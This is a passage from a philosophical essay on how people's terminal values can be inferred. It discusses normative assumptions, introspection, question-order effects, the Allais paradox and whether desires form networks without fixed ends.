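To break the tie, we need assumptions about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. We might assume, for example, that people usually succeed at easy tasks, that someone who screams and pulls her hand out of a fire dislikes being burned, or that a person who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions.

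Most experiments on motives need only modest assumptions. When Elaine's observers stayed although they could leave, Batson assumed that they had understood the offer and knew how to leave. It would be unreasonable to doubt this. The assumptions become controversial when a hedonist says that people regularly misjudge what will please them, because people often do make that mistake.

Seeing how a person reaches a decision may help us tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think, based on his behaviour, that he holds the tens. We could tell which she wanted if we could see whether her decision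 depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, and which represent Bob. Similarly, neuroscientists who measure pleasure can call a pattern of brain activity "liking" only because they already trust some outward sign of it, such as a rat licking its lips or a person saying the chocolate is good. In practice we would watch Alice play another game in which she knew Bob's cards, but we would need assumptions to interpret her play there too.

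### Why asking is not enough

We could ask people what they want for its own sake, and the comparison of futures relies on such answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several reasons for caution. In a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, people's judgments about their own values varied with the order of the questions. People also tend to overlook their own biases. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

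People are also unsure when they have made a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices between gambles:

1. A certain $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
2. An 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and try for the five million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both answers. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each side, so the side with the higher expected utility in the first must also have it in the second. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied such choices in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone whose answers conflict may therefore have no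 settled view about which one was the mistake.

The same could happen with Ruth. She may accept the headache if we first ask whether a good person would ignore a thousand people in agony, because she wants to live up to her own answer, but refuse it if we first ask how much she hates headaches. We should vary the order and wording of the questions, and give more weight to preferences that stay the same. A stable answer can still be wrong. If everyone in her community admires concern for strangers, she may sincerely report that concern under every wording and never act on it.

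Mill's self-observation and the chain of reasons that stops at enjoyment both rely on introspection, so the weakness of introspection undermines this evidence for hedonism. Hedonists sometimes use the same weakness to dismiss people who say they care about truth or strangers.

### Desires without fixed ends

All these tests assume that people have terminal values. Some people doubt this and think that desires form a network in which each supports others and none is terminal. Ruth goes walking to see her friends. She values them partly because they keep her cheerful, and she wants to be cheerful partly so that she has the energy to walk. On this view, calling a desire terminal means only that we have not yet traced what it depends on.

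If this is right, the extended proposal is false, but so is every rival list. The network view also fits how desires come and go. A man may want to play chess when he is rested, think of nothing but food when he is hungry, and want only to run when a dog attacks him. These desires may replace one another without serving any common purpose.

Yet the links between desires do not show that each is only a means. Suppose a man wants to marry his girlfriend and also wants her to be happy. He expects the marriage to make her happy, so the desires support each other. Then he learns that it would make her miserable. If he wanted to marry her only to make her happy, he would no longer want to. Many men would still want both and be torn. For them, neither desire is merely a means to the other. Each may still depend on something else, which we can test by removing other expected effects.

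In a true circle, everything would be wanted only for the sake of something else in it. Such a circle is harder to find than it seems. For example, three friends might go to a concert that none of them wants to hear, each only because the other two are going. Their plans support one another, but each friend wants to please the others or spend the evening with them, and the concert doesn't explain that desire.

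A terminal value also does not have to be permanent. Something a person wants for its own sake now may have been only a means last year, and she may not want it at all next year. A boy can want to finish his sandcastle for its own sake at noon and have forgotten it by supper. Anyone who reports a test of terminal values therefore has to say when it was done, and anyone who wants to know what a person values over a lifetime has to repeat it.

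The extended proposal implies that whatever a person ultimately wants at any time is on its short list, so it can't be defended by pointing out that people's ultimate ends change. If a woman of forty wants to know who murdered her brother, for its own sake, the proposal is false of her at forty, even if she no longer cares by fifty.
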